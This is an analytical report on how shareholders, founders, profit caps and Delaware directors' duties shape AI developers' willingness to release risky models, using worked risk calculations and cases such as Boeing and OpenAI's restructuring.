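| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Outside shareholders didn't want the audit committee to oversee AI, though they can evidently vote almost as a bloc when they support something. Some may have thought the change unnecessary because Alphabet had set up a risk and compliance committee the previous October. Even the proposal's supporters argued partly from Alphabet's own interests, warning in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that poor oversight could lead to expensive lawsuits and repairs.

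Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, has very broad holdings and did act on a possible misuse. It supported the proposal on cloud customers' data, which concerned surveillance and military targeting by governments, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). The proposal still won only 6% of the vote.

Savers may want more oversight of AI than their fund managers vote for. FF News reports that the pension provider PensionBee found 45% of its customers supported a proposal for an AI risk committee at Amazon, and that the proposal won about 10% of the shareholder vote. PensionBee's customers are not typical of Amazon's shareholders, but the gap is large.

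The most active critics among investors focus on returns. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society. In October 2026 the group asked three of the banks handling Anthropic's share sale to postpone it and urged pension funds to be cautious. In its proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks what revenue their AI spending has produced.

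Shareholders may soon have fewer chances to put proposals to companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Microsoft has promised to keep accepting them through 2027, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Under a Delaware ruling, directors don't have to manage a company for the benefit of its shareholders' other holdings (see *What the law requires of directors*).

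### Founders, employees, suppliers and lenders

Founders have the opposite problem from index funds, because most of their wealth is in one company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, Lichtenberg reports, worth some $20 billion at the listing price. Consider a founder with $20 billion in the example's debt-free developer and $1 billion elsewhere, to whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. With wealth in billions of dollars, this founder breaks even when

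(1 − p) × ln 23 + p × ln 1 = ln 21

or p = 2.9%, less than a third of the 9.1% that a shareholder indifferent to risk would accept. If holding back would lose 30% of the company to a rival, the founder accepts 13.6%. Fear of losing a fortune therefore does much of the work of diversification, but competition undoes it.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A person who plans to spend billions on charity may value the last billion nearly as much as the first, and so may be more willing to gamble with it. Founders also want to win, and some believe the world is safer if they do, but a calculation about wealth includes neither motive.

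Employees may hold shares or options. An option to buy at today's price pays nothing unless the price rises, so an employee who considered only that payoff would support the release unless it was certain to fail. But the employee could also lose a salary and a career. Jensen and Meckling observe that managers whose skills are tied to one company have a reason to avoid bankruptcy even when shareholders would profit from taking the risk.

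Employees also know more than outside investors about the danger, and some act on it. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Employees' shares give them little say. Anthropic's employees have special shares that let them vote on only a few matters, and the shares Alphabet gives its staff carry no vote.

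Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, and cloud companies like these profit from a developer's growth as both shareholders and suppliers. Suppose a cloud company owns a tenth of the example's developer. A successful release adds $10 billion to the value of its stake and $30 billion to its profits from selling computing. A disaster costs it the whole $100 billion stake and $60 billion of profit on existing contracts. The cloud company's break-even risk of disaster is therefore 20%, more than twice the ordinary shareholder's. If the disaster would also cost its other businesses $250 billion, its break-even risk falls to 8.9%.

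A chip maker that sells to every developer has no reason to care which of them wins, but it would lose sales if they all slowed down. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so it could gain if Anthropic alone held back. These companies can influence a developer without having votes. Anthropic must keep selling its models to pay for the computing it has promised to buy, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal by offering him a job.

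Lenders are the most cautious investors, since they can lose their loan and gain nothing beyond the agreed interest. They could write limits on releases into the loan. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such terms can give full protection, because they would have to cover almost every decision and lenders would end up running the company. Even perfect terms would protect only the lenders, not the people a release could harm. The owners and lenders of the developer funded half by debt have $1,000 billion to lose between them, so their best bargain would still allow releases with a risk of up to 9.1%, the same limit as if it had no debt. Anthropic has little debt anyway, since according to Mowshowitz, the notes it issued have in effect become shares.

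### Investors who would be victims too

Fear of their own death restrains shareholders less when they own more of the developer. Suppose the disaster is extinction and a person values their own life at $10 million, meaning they would want $10,000 to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death. A saver with $100,000 in an index fund has about $1,640 in the developer and would gain $164 from the release, so they should accept a risk of only about 1 in 60,000. Someone with $1 million in the developer would gain $100,000 and accept a risk of 0.9%. A founder with $20 billion in the developer would gain $2 billion and accept 4.8%, even if they valued survival as highly as their whole fortune.

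Society's limit is far lower, about 1 in 53,000 if each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million. The ordinary saver has a similar limit even with no concern for other people, but has no influence over the release. The founder, who has the most influence, would accept a risk about 2,500 times society's limit.

Rivals weaken the restraint further, because a founder who expects someone else to release an equally dangerous model gains little safety by holding back. An investor who hopes AI will cure a disease that would otherwise kill them has a personal reason to hurry. Rich people can also usually protect themselves better than others can in a catastrophe short of extinction.

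Fear of extinction doesn't make it more expensive for a developer to raise money either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that investors presumably place no value on payments that arrive after everyone is dead. An investor choosing between a developer's shares and a government bond can therefore ignore that possibility, since both would be worthless. Anthropic spent 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages on risks, according to Ortutay, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's duties to the public might put some investors off. Even so, Anthropic's shares rose 47% above the listing price in about two weeks.

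Some dangers may attract investors. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) proposes that people buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their jobs, because the shares should do well if that happens. In the model, a 1% chance of such an upheaval makes the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares. A higher chance of extinction narrows that gap. Chen had AI agents write the paper and says that another of its results is wrong as stated, so the model is better evidence that the motive is possible than that it is strong.

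Fear of extinction should raise interest rates, because people who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more. Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

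In the simplest model, the average fall in yields corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless plenty. The fall could equally mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or that AI profits go to rich people who put them into safe bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a model that its developer kept under its own control, but rose by about as much around releases of models that anyone can download, which no developer can recall. The rise could reflect either greater fear of catastrophe or hopes of faster growth.

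## Capped profits

The owners in the examples above accept a risky release because they collect the whole gain. A *profit cap* takes away part of that gain by contractually limiting what an investor can receive, usually to a multiple of the sum invested.

OpenAI introduced the best-known caps in March 2019, when it was a nonprofit that needed more money than donors would give. It set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, to take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment and that everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately, capped employees' returns too, and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put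 OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns.

Details of the later caps became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. A federal court's ruling from early 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), includes Microsoft's terms.

| Investment | Sum invested | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
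| First round, 2019 | Over $100 million | Over $10 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

Microsoft could therefore receive $92 billion on $13 billion invested, before any increases.

### How a cap changes a gamble

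Suppose an investor has put $1 billion into a company. The company can choose a project that will pay this investor $20 billion for certain, or one with an even chance of paying $60 billion or nothing. A cap of 100 times the investment is $100 billion, so it affects neither project. The gamble pays $30 billion on average, and the investor prefers it to the certain $20 billion. With a cap of 30 times, the gamble pays at most $30 billion and averages $15 billion, so the investor prefers the certain $20 billion.

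In general, let S be the sure sum, G what the gamble pays if it succeeds, q the chance of success and C the most the cap allows. The investor gambles if

q × min(G, C) > min(S, C)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. A cap can restrain the investor only if the gamble's good outcome lies above it, since otherwise C drops out of the formula. Even that may not be enough. With a cap of 50 times, the gamble in the example still averages $25 billion and the investor still takes it. To change the investor's mind, the cap must be below S/q, which here is $40 billion.

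If the gamble fails, the investor loses $1 billion with or without a cap, however much harm the failure does to other people. A cap also discourages projects that aren't dangerous. The capped investor would turn down the same gamble on a harmless new drug, even though the gamble is worth more on average than the sure sum.

Much like a lender, an investor who has reached the cap can still lose money but can't gain any more. The owners of the $1,000 billion developer in the previous section accepted a 9.1% risk of catastrophe for a $100 billion gain. If caps limited them to $1,050 billion in total, they would accept only a 4.8% risk, and at $1,000 billion or less they would accept none. When a company is worth much more than its caps, its investors also have little reason to resist spending on safety, because the money comes out of the nonprofit's share.

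### Caps that are too high or keep rising

OpenAI's caps were far from having that effect at first. According to the court's ruling, the nonprofit would receive the remaining profits only after payouts "north of $250 billion". In 2019, OpenAI had no products and expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

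Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the email from a filing by Musk's lawyers. The same filing alleges that Microsoft halved its planned first investment, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to commercialise, and later made its $10 billion investment depend on OpenAI reaching $100 million in revenue. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to pick damaging passages, but the alleged behaviour is what the formula predicts from an investor far below its cap.

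A rising cap may stop restraining investors. In the worked example, a cap of 30 times that grows by 20% a year reaches 36 times after one year. After two years it reaches 43 times, which is above the threshold of 40, so the investor again prefers the gamble. Microsoft's $60 billion limit would have passed $124 billion after four 20% increases and $371 billion after ten.

However, a fixed cap gives investors a motive to hurry, because $20 billion received in ten years is worth only $7.7 billion today to someone who discounts the future at 10% a year. For an AI developer, hurrying may mean releasing models early. A cap that rose by 10% a year would remove this motive, but one that rose by 20% a year may outgrow the company's value and never limit investors' profits.

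### The nonprofit and the employees

Whoever receives the money above the cap gains from large outcomes. In the example with a cap of 30 times, the nonprofit gets nothing from the sure $20 billion. If the gamble succeeds, it gets the $30 billion that the investor can't keep, so the gamble is worth $15 billion to the nonprofit on average. A nonprofit that cared only about money would choose the gamble that its investor refuses, and OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company.

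David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, described how steep this incentive was. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion, only $6.08 billion of it to the nonprofit, before it reached the residual profits, which would all go to the nonprofit. If total payouts doubled to $550 billion, the nonprofit's share would rise from $6 billion to $281 billion, while the investors would receive nothing extra. Schizer added that the 20% yearly increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual, so it would need an even larger success to collect any of the residual.

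A board that puts its mission first should also count the harm a release might do to others. To protect that judgment, OpenAI's 2019 rules let only directors without a personal stake vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the nonprofit itself still stood to gain from a huge success, and a board that expects to spend a trillion dollars well can sincerely believe that taking a dangerous risk serves its mission.

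Employees' caps may also differ from the investors'. OpenAI never published the terms, and the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* describes the workings of employee equity as unclear. In November 2023, according to Heath, OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of buying out the employees' equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with the vested shares of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. An employee with a cap of 100 times would favour the gamble that an investor with a cap of 30 times refuses. Employees build and test the models, and their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back in November 2023. A low cap on outside investors may therefore achieve little if employees have a high one.

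### Sharing a windfall

Supporters of caps care at least as much about who gets the money as about risk. Altman said in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything people could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should own that. *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the remark. Caps may also influence who invests. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, reads the capped-profit design as an attempt to attract people who shared OpenAI's long-term aims.

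A company can share extreme profits without capping anyone's return. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The commitment costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. It would also cover a whole company's profits, whereas OpenAI negotiated its caps with one investor at a time.

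The clause restrains risk less than a cap does because the company gives away only part of the windfall. If the company in the example gave away half of everything above $20 billion, a successful gamble would leave the investor with $40 billion. The gamble would then be worth $20 billion on average, so the investor would be indifferent between it and the sure sum. Under the cap of 30 times, the investor clearly prefers the sure sum.

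*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which no company can win a windfall without risking disaster. If every company has pledged part of the windfall, each has less to gain from winning and less reason to cut corners on safety. The effect is weaker when the money goes to causes a company values almost as highly as its own profits, because the company loses little by donating. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case, since it would have been both the donor and the recipient.

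The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the windfall clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. Profit caps and any other measure that depends on a windfall have the same weakness. If an AI release causes a disaster and there are no profits, neither the clause nor a cap gives victims anything.

### The cost of raising money

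A cap costs investors most when the investment is a long shot. Suppose a $1 billion investment has a one-in-twenty chance of paying $60 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Capping the return at 30 times the stake cuts the investment's average value from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. An investor who wants to double their money on average would refuse the capped version. This is presumably why OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the stake for its first investors and at only six times for Microsoft in later rounds, when failure had become less likely. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the $92 billion in court by pointing out that the return could also have been zero or negative.

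By December 2024 OpenAI's estimate of $10 billion was badly out of date. OpenAI (2024) wrote that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that at this scale its backers "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". According to Fortune (2024), some potential investors may already have turned OpenAI down because of its structure and the cap. But OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history, so the caps had not cut it off from investors. Some of those investors, though, may have expected the structure to change.

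### Why OpenAI dropped its caps

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. All its owners now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares later.

Altman had given the reasons that May in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. The caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", he wrote, but no longer did now that there were many strong AI companies. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), added that the nonprofit would now have major resources before AGI arrived instead of waiting for profits to exceed the caps.

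The argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because if rivals were going to compete the profits away, the caps would never bind and investors would lose nothing by keeping them. But SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The restructuring changed more than the caps, so the caps alone don't explain the $10 billion difference. Competition also strengthens the motive to race, which caps might have weakened. A stronger version of Altman's argument is that if only one company caps its investors' returns, it will lose capital to rivals that don't, and the race will continue without it.

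Critics focused on what the nonprofit gave up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compares the deal to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) is more cautious because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the full terms of the caps or the new share rights. The statement calls the exchange a loss for the public unless the nonprofit's new holdings are worth as much as its old claim.

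The 2023 figures from the trial allow a rough comparison between the nonprofit's old claim and its 26% stake. If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion, its valuation in the deal, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion under the old terms. A single 20% increase in everyone else's caps would have reduced that to $177 billion, and the claims of investors who joined after 2023 would have reduced it further. At a total payout of $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received only about $4 billion under the old terms, compared with $52 billion from a 26% stake. With the caps fixed at their 2023 level, the old claim was worth more than the stake at any total payout above about $363 billion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit will have given up $4.7 trillion in exchange for $1.3 trillion and whatever the extra shares bring.

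The exchange also changed each side's incentives around a risky release. Investors' returns are again uncapped. The nonprofit now shares in moderate success, so it has more to lose from a failed gamble than it did when nearly all its money depended on enormous success. But it receives the extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this will make it favour speed when the public needs caution. The nonprofit's old claim rewarded enormous success even more heavily, though it set no deadline.

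Other critics quoted by jeanne-s (2026) argue that investors such as SoftBank used their money to get the caps removed, which was just the kind of private influence the caps existed to prevent. Musk's lawsuit didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the jury rejected his claims in May 2026 for being filed too late (Fortune, 2026).

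## What the law requires of directors

Executives, not investors, approve releases, under a board of directors. The third premise of the argument is that these executives and directors act for the owners. Suppose the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation faces the release described at the start, with its 1% chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe. On average, the release gains the owners $84 billion and costs society $61 billion. Unless a statute forbids the release, Delaware law would almost certainly let the board approve it, though it would also let the board refuse.

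Delaware law matters because most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Those two are public benefit corporations, so they must also weigh the interests of outsiders (see *Public benefit corporations*), but most of the rules below still apply to them.

### Approving the release

Directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In the leading case, Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the contract, even though the sale price was well above the market price. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) quotes the case as requiring directors to consider "all material information reasonably available to them". The duty of loyalty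 requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not for their own.

A careful board would therefore read the safety team's results, ask where the 1% estimate came from and hear from anyone who disagreed. If its members then voted in good faith and without a conflict of interest, the *business judgment rule* would protect them. Under this rule, courts presume that such directors decided properly and do not ask whether the risk was worth taking.

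Even careless directors would probably pay no damages. After Van Gorkom, Delaware allowed *exculpation*, a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies adopted one. The clause can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022 it can also cover senior officers, but not in lawsuits brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive who released a model with gross negligence could therefore still owe the company damages. Gross negligence is a demanding test, since Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, treats it in company law as close to recklessness.

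### Whose losses count

If directors breach their duties, the claim against them belongs to the company. Shareholders can bring it on the company's behalf in a *derivative suit*, but they must usually first show that the board can't judge the claim impartially. Any damages go to the company.

People injured by a model can sue the company, but they can't bring a shareholders' claim against its directors. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's board. The judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) called the dead and their families the primary victims, but said the lawsuit concerned "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders".

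Damages therefore measure what the company lost. In the example, the catastrophe destroys a company worth $1.5 trillion. Even if a court ordered the directors to repay all of that value and they could, the award would equal about 9% of the harm. The other $14.5 trillion is uncovered harm, which costs the shareholders nothing. Perfect enforcement of directors' duties would therefore produce only the level of care that suits the owners in Shavell's model. Shareholders of Tokyo Electric also sued its former directors for the company's losses after the Fukushima nuclear accident (see *Evidence from other industries: what happens when owners bear more of the loss*).

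### Shareholders' other investments

Directors might take more of the harm into account if they had to protect everything their shareholders own. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued for such a duty in a suit against Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. He said they raised Meta's profits in ways that damaged the wider economy, such as by promoting posts that spread misinformation. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also held shares in a broad range of other companies, so the damage would reduce the value of those holdings.

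Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of the company they direct, and must try to increase that company's long-term value. In an earlier example, an owner with nothing else at stake accepted a 9.1% risk of catastrophe, while a fund that held the whole market accepted only 1.4%. Under *McRitchie*, directors may use the 9.1% figure even if such funds hold most of the company's shares.

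Laster also doubted that a wider duty would help the public. Directors who served the owners of every competing company might raise prices instead of competing, as the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock had warned. Such a duty might discourage AI developers from racing, but it might equally discourage them from cutting prices. A company can still adopt the wider duty in its charter, and Laster drafted sample wording. But founders who control a company have little reason to do so. Zuckerberg had majority control of Meta with 13.6% of its equity, and Laster ruled that having so much personal wealth in one company's shares did not create a conflict of interest.

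### Refusing the release

That ruling doesn't force a board to ignore outsiders. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah won't stay valuable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on a board's freedom to reduce such harm. But a board that refused a release with a 1% chance of destroying the company would have an obvious business reason, and no court would check whether the refusal cost shareholders $84 billion on average.

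Directors risk having a decision struck down when they disclaim any interest in shareholders' returns. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who together controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist, defended an anti-takeover measure as protection for its community-minded culture. The court struck the measure down because they hadn't adopted it to benefit shareholders. Directors who sell control of a company for cash must also seek the best price, so the board of an ordinary AI developer couldn't accept a lower offer from a buyer it considered more careful.

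McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway, but they point to other rules and customs that push managers towards profit. Shareholders elect the directors, and companies commonly pay directors partly in shares. Outsiders have no vote and cannot sue directors for breach of their duties. The third premise therefore holds for an ordinary company, but mainly because of how directors are chosen and paid, since Delaware law seldom compels them to take a particular risk.

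### The oversight duty

Directors also have an *oversight duty*, which requires them to set up reporting on central risks and to respond to warnings. It is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, and called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes that remark as still true.

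Plaintiffs have to prove bad faith. They can do so by showing that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its reports. Because bad faith is a form of disloyalty, exculpation doesn't protect directors who lose.

Courts apply the duty of oversight mainly to lawbreaking and are reluctant to extend it to business risk. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for ignoring warnings about the mortgage market before the bank lost billions in the financial crisis. The court dismissed most of the case in 2009, including the oversight claim, reasoning that it is almost impossible to determine in hindsight whether directors judged a business risk correctly.

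A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds more closely resembles AI misuse. Hackers hid malicious code in a product that SolarWinds then sent to thousands of customers. As Zurn recounts, the judge held that, where no statute or regulation applies, directors must decide as a business matter how much to spend on preventing crimes by third parties against the company. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, although he could imagine an extreme case in which one might. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a power grid, the developer's directors could likewise argue that how much to spend on safeguards was a business decision.

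The duty becomes stricter where safety is central to the business. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. According to Mondaq, the company recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and needed a rescue that heavily diluted its shareholders. Inspections had already found worsening problems, but there was no record that the board discussed them. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

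In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let an oversight claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. For the purposes of the ruling, she accepted allegations that no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. One of the lead plaintiffs, quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), said it was the largest settlement of a Delaware oversight case up to that time.

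Insurers paid Boeing the whole sum, and the directors themselves paid nothing. Insurers usually pay in such cases (see *Insurance for directors and for the company*). The crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), so the company recovered about 1.2% of its loss. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

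In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing jet in flight, because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again. By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own papers. Judge Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026 because most of the reports described general manufacturing risks, problems that managers were already working on, or matters unrelated to the missing bolts. Treating these "yellow flags" as proof of bad faith would have punished the board for informing itself.

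An AI developer's board that never asked about dangerous capabilities would resemble Boeing's board before the crashes. But a board that heard about the 1% risk in detail, questioned the safety team and approved the release anyway would be in a much stronger legal position. The oversight duty gives directors good reason to find out about a danger, which may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't stop them from accepting the risk. Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the case shows how detailed records of an engaged board help to defeat oversight claims.

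Shareholders also depend on company records to bring a claim. Delaware lets them inspect some records before suing, but a 2025 amendment limited most requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A safety researcher's email warning executives might stay hidden if the warning never reached the board.

Very few oversight cases against directors come to trial. The first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), concerned Facebook's privacy violations and began in July 2025. It settled after a day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The investors originally sought at least $7 billion and got $190 million for the company, which insurers will pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the limits of directors' liability remained unsettled because no oversight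 trial had yet been completed.

### Why a safety statute changes the analysis

A board can choose a risky business plan as long as it doesn't deliberately break the law for profit. The leading case followed a 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive had knowingly violated mine safety laws to cut costs. In 2011 the judge, Leo Strine, found that they had a plausible claim of disloyalty against the company's leaders. But he refused to block Massey's sale to a competitor, and the sale ended the shareholders' right to pursue the claim on Massey's behalf.

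Directors who knowingly break the law breach their duty of loyalty even if shareholders profit, and neither exculpation nor the business judgment rule protects them. Some economists had argued that a company should break a regulation if the profit exceeds the penalty, just as it might break a contract and pay damages, but Laster wrote that this view is wrong under Delaware corporate law.

A safety law with small fines can therefore have a large effect on directors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, a hundred-thousandth of the $100 billion that the release in the example would add. A company that treated the fine as a price would pay it, but Delaware law doesn't allow a board to approve a release it knows is illegal.

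California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't ban dangerous releases, but the internal reports make it harder for a board to say that nobody warned it.

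Each developer writes its own plan, so the law restricts directors most when the plan promises most. If the plan forbids releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, directors who knowingly approve such a release break the law. If it promises only to "consider" the danger, they probably don't, which gives lawyers who want to protect directors a reason to keep the plan vague. A company can also amend its plan if it publishes and explains the change.

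New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made the 1% risk a legal question for the board rather than a business judgment, but the final version dropped it. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a ban because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

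Even under these laws, plaintiffs would have to show that directors knew of the violation. Zurn distinguishes purposeful lawbreaking from imperfect compliance, and a board would not be liable if it believed in good faith that its safeguards met a vague standard. Damages would still cover only the company's loss.

### Whether courts will ask more of AI boards

Petrin found almost no court decisions on what directors must do about AI, and expects judges to adapt existing duties rather than invent new ones. He thinks Marchand and later cases may have tightened those duties, which could make claims against directors easier where AI is central to a company's business. Lawsuits by injured people should also put directors on notice. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a young user, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards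 would do about the verdict. Petrin thinks it would be hard to defend directors who took no steps against similar harms.

That argument works best for harms that have already happened, such as suicides after long conversations with a chatbot. Directors can't have ignored an earlier verdict about a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers warn of such catastrophes in public, but under the 2026 Boeing decision, knowing about a general danger isn't the same as being warned of a specific disaster. Petrin, citing the law professor Pierluigi Matera, adds that opaque AI systems make warning signs harder for managers to recognise.

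Strine, who wrote the Massey decision, has moved closer to the reformers' view. In 2012 and 2015 he argued that society should protect outsiders through regulation and should expect companies to seek profit by every legal means. Since leaving the bench, he has written that corporate power weakens such regulation and that company law should do more. Laster notes this change but still considers company law the wrong tool, partly because companies could move to another state if Delaware made its law stricter.

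Petrin expects personal fault to matter less in the long run, as AI takes over more of managers' decisions, and would make the company itself responsible for using AI safely. Victims would then not have to prove which manager was at fault, though this wouldn't help them collect more than the company owns.

### Creditors of a failing company

Victims become creditors once a court awards them damages, so a duty to creditors might seem to protect them. A footnote in a 1991 Delaware case, Credit Lyonnais, gives an example of risk shifting. A company owes bondholders $12 million, and its only asset is a $51 million court award under appeal. An offer to settle for $17.5 million is worth more to the company as a whole than the appeal. But shareholders would get $5.5 million from the settlement and an average of $9.75 million from the appeal. The judge suggested that directors of a company close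 to insolvency could settle anyway.

Directors may protect creditors in this way, but they don't have to. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that creditors can't sue directors directly for breach of these duties, and can bring a derivative suit only once the company is actually insolvent. In an earlier example, the owners of an indebted AI developer would accept a 66.7% chance of catastrophe to avoid falling behind a rival. That company was still worth $200 billion more than it owed, so its lenders couldn't have brought either kind of suit.

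People who might be injured later have even less protection. On the day of the release, the company worth $1.5 trillion faces an expected liability of $160 billion and is plainly solvent. By the time the catastrophe makes it insolvent, the directors have already made the decision. A bankruptcy trustee could then sue them for the creditors' benefit, and might argue that the unpaid judgments count as part of the company's loss. The trustee would still have to overcome the business judgment rule and exculpation, and could collect no more than the directors and their insurers had.

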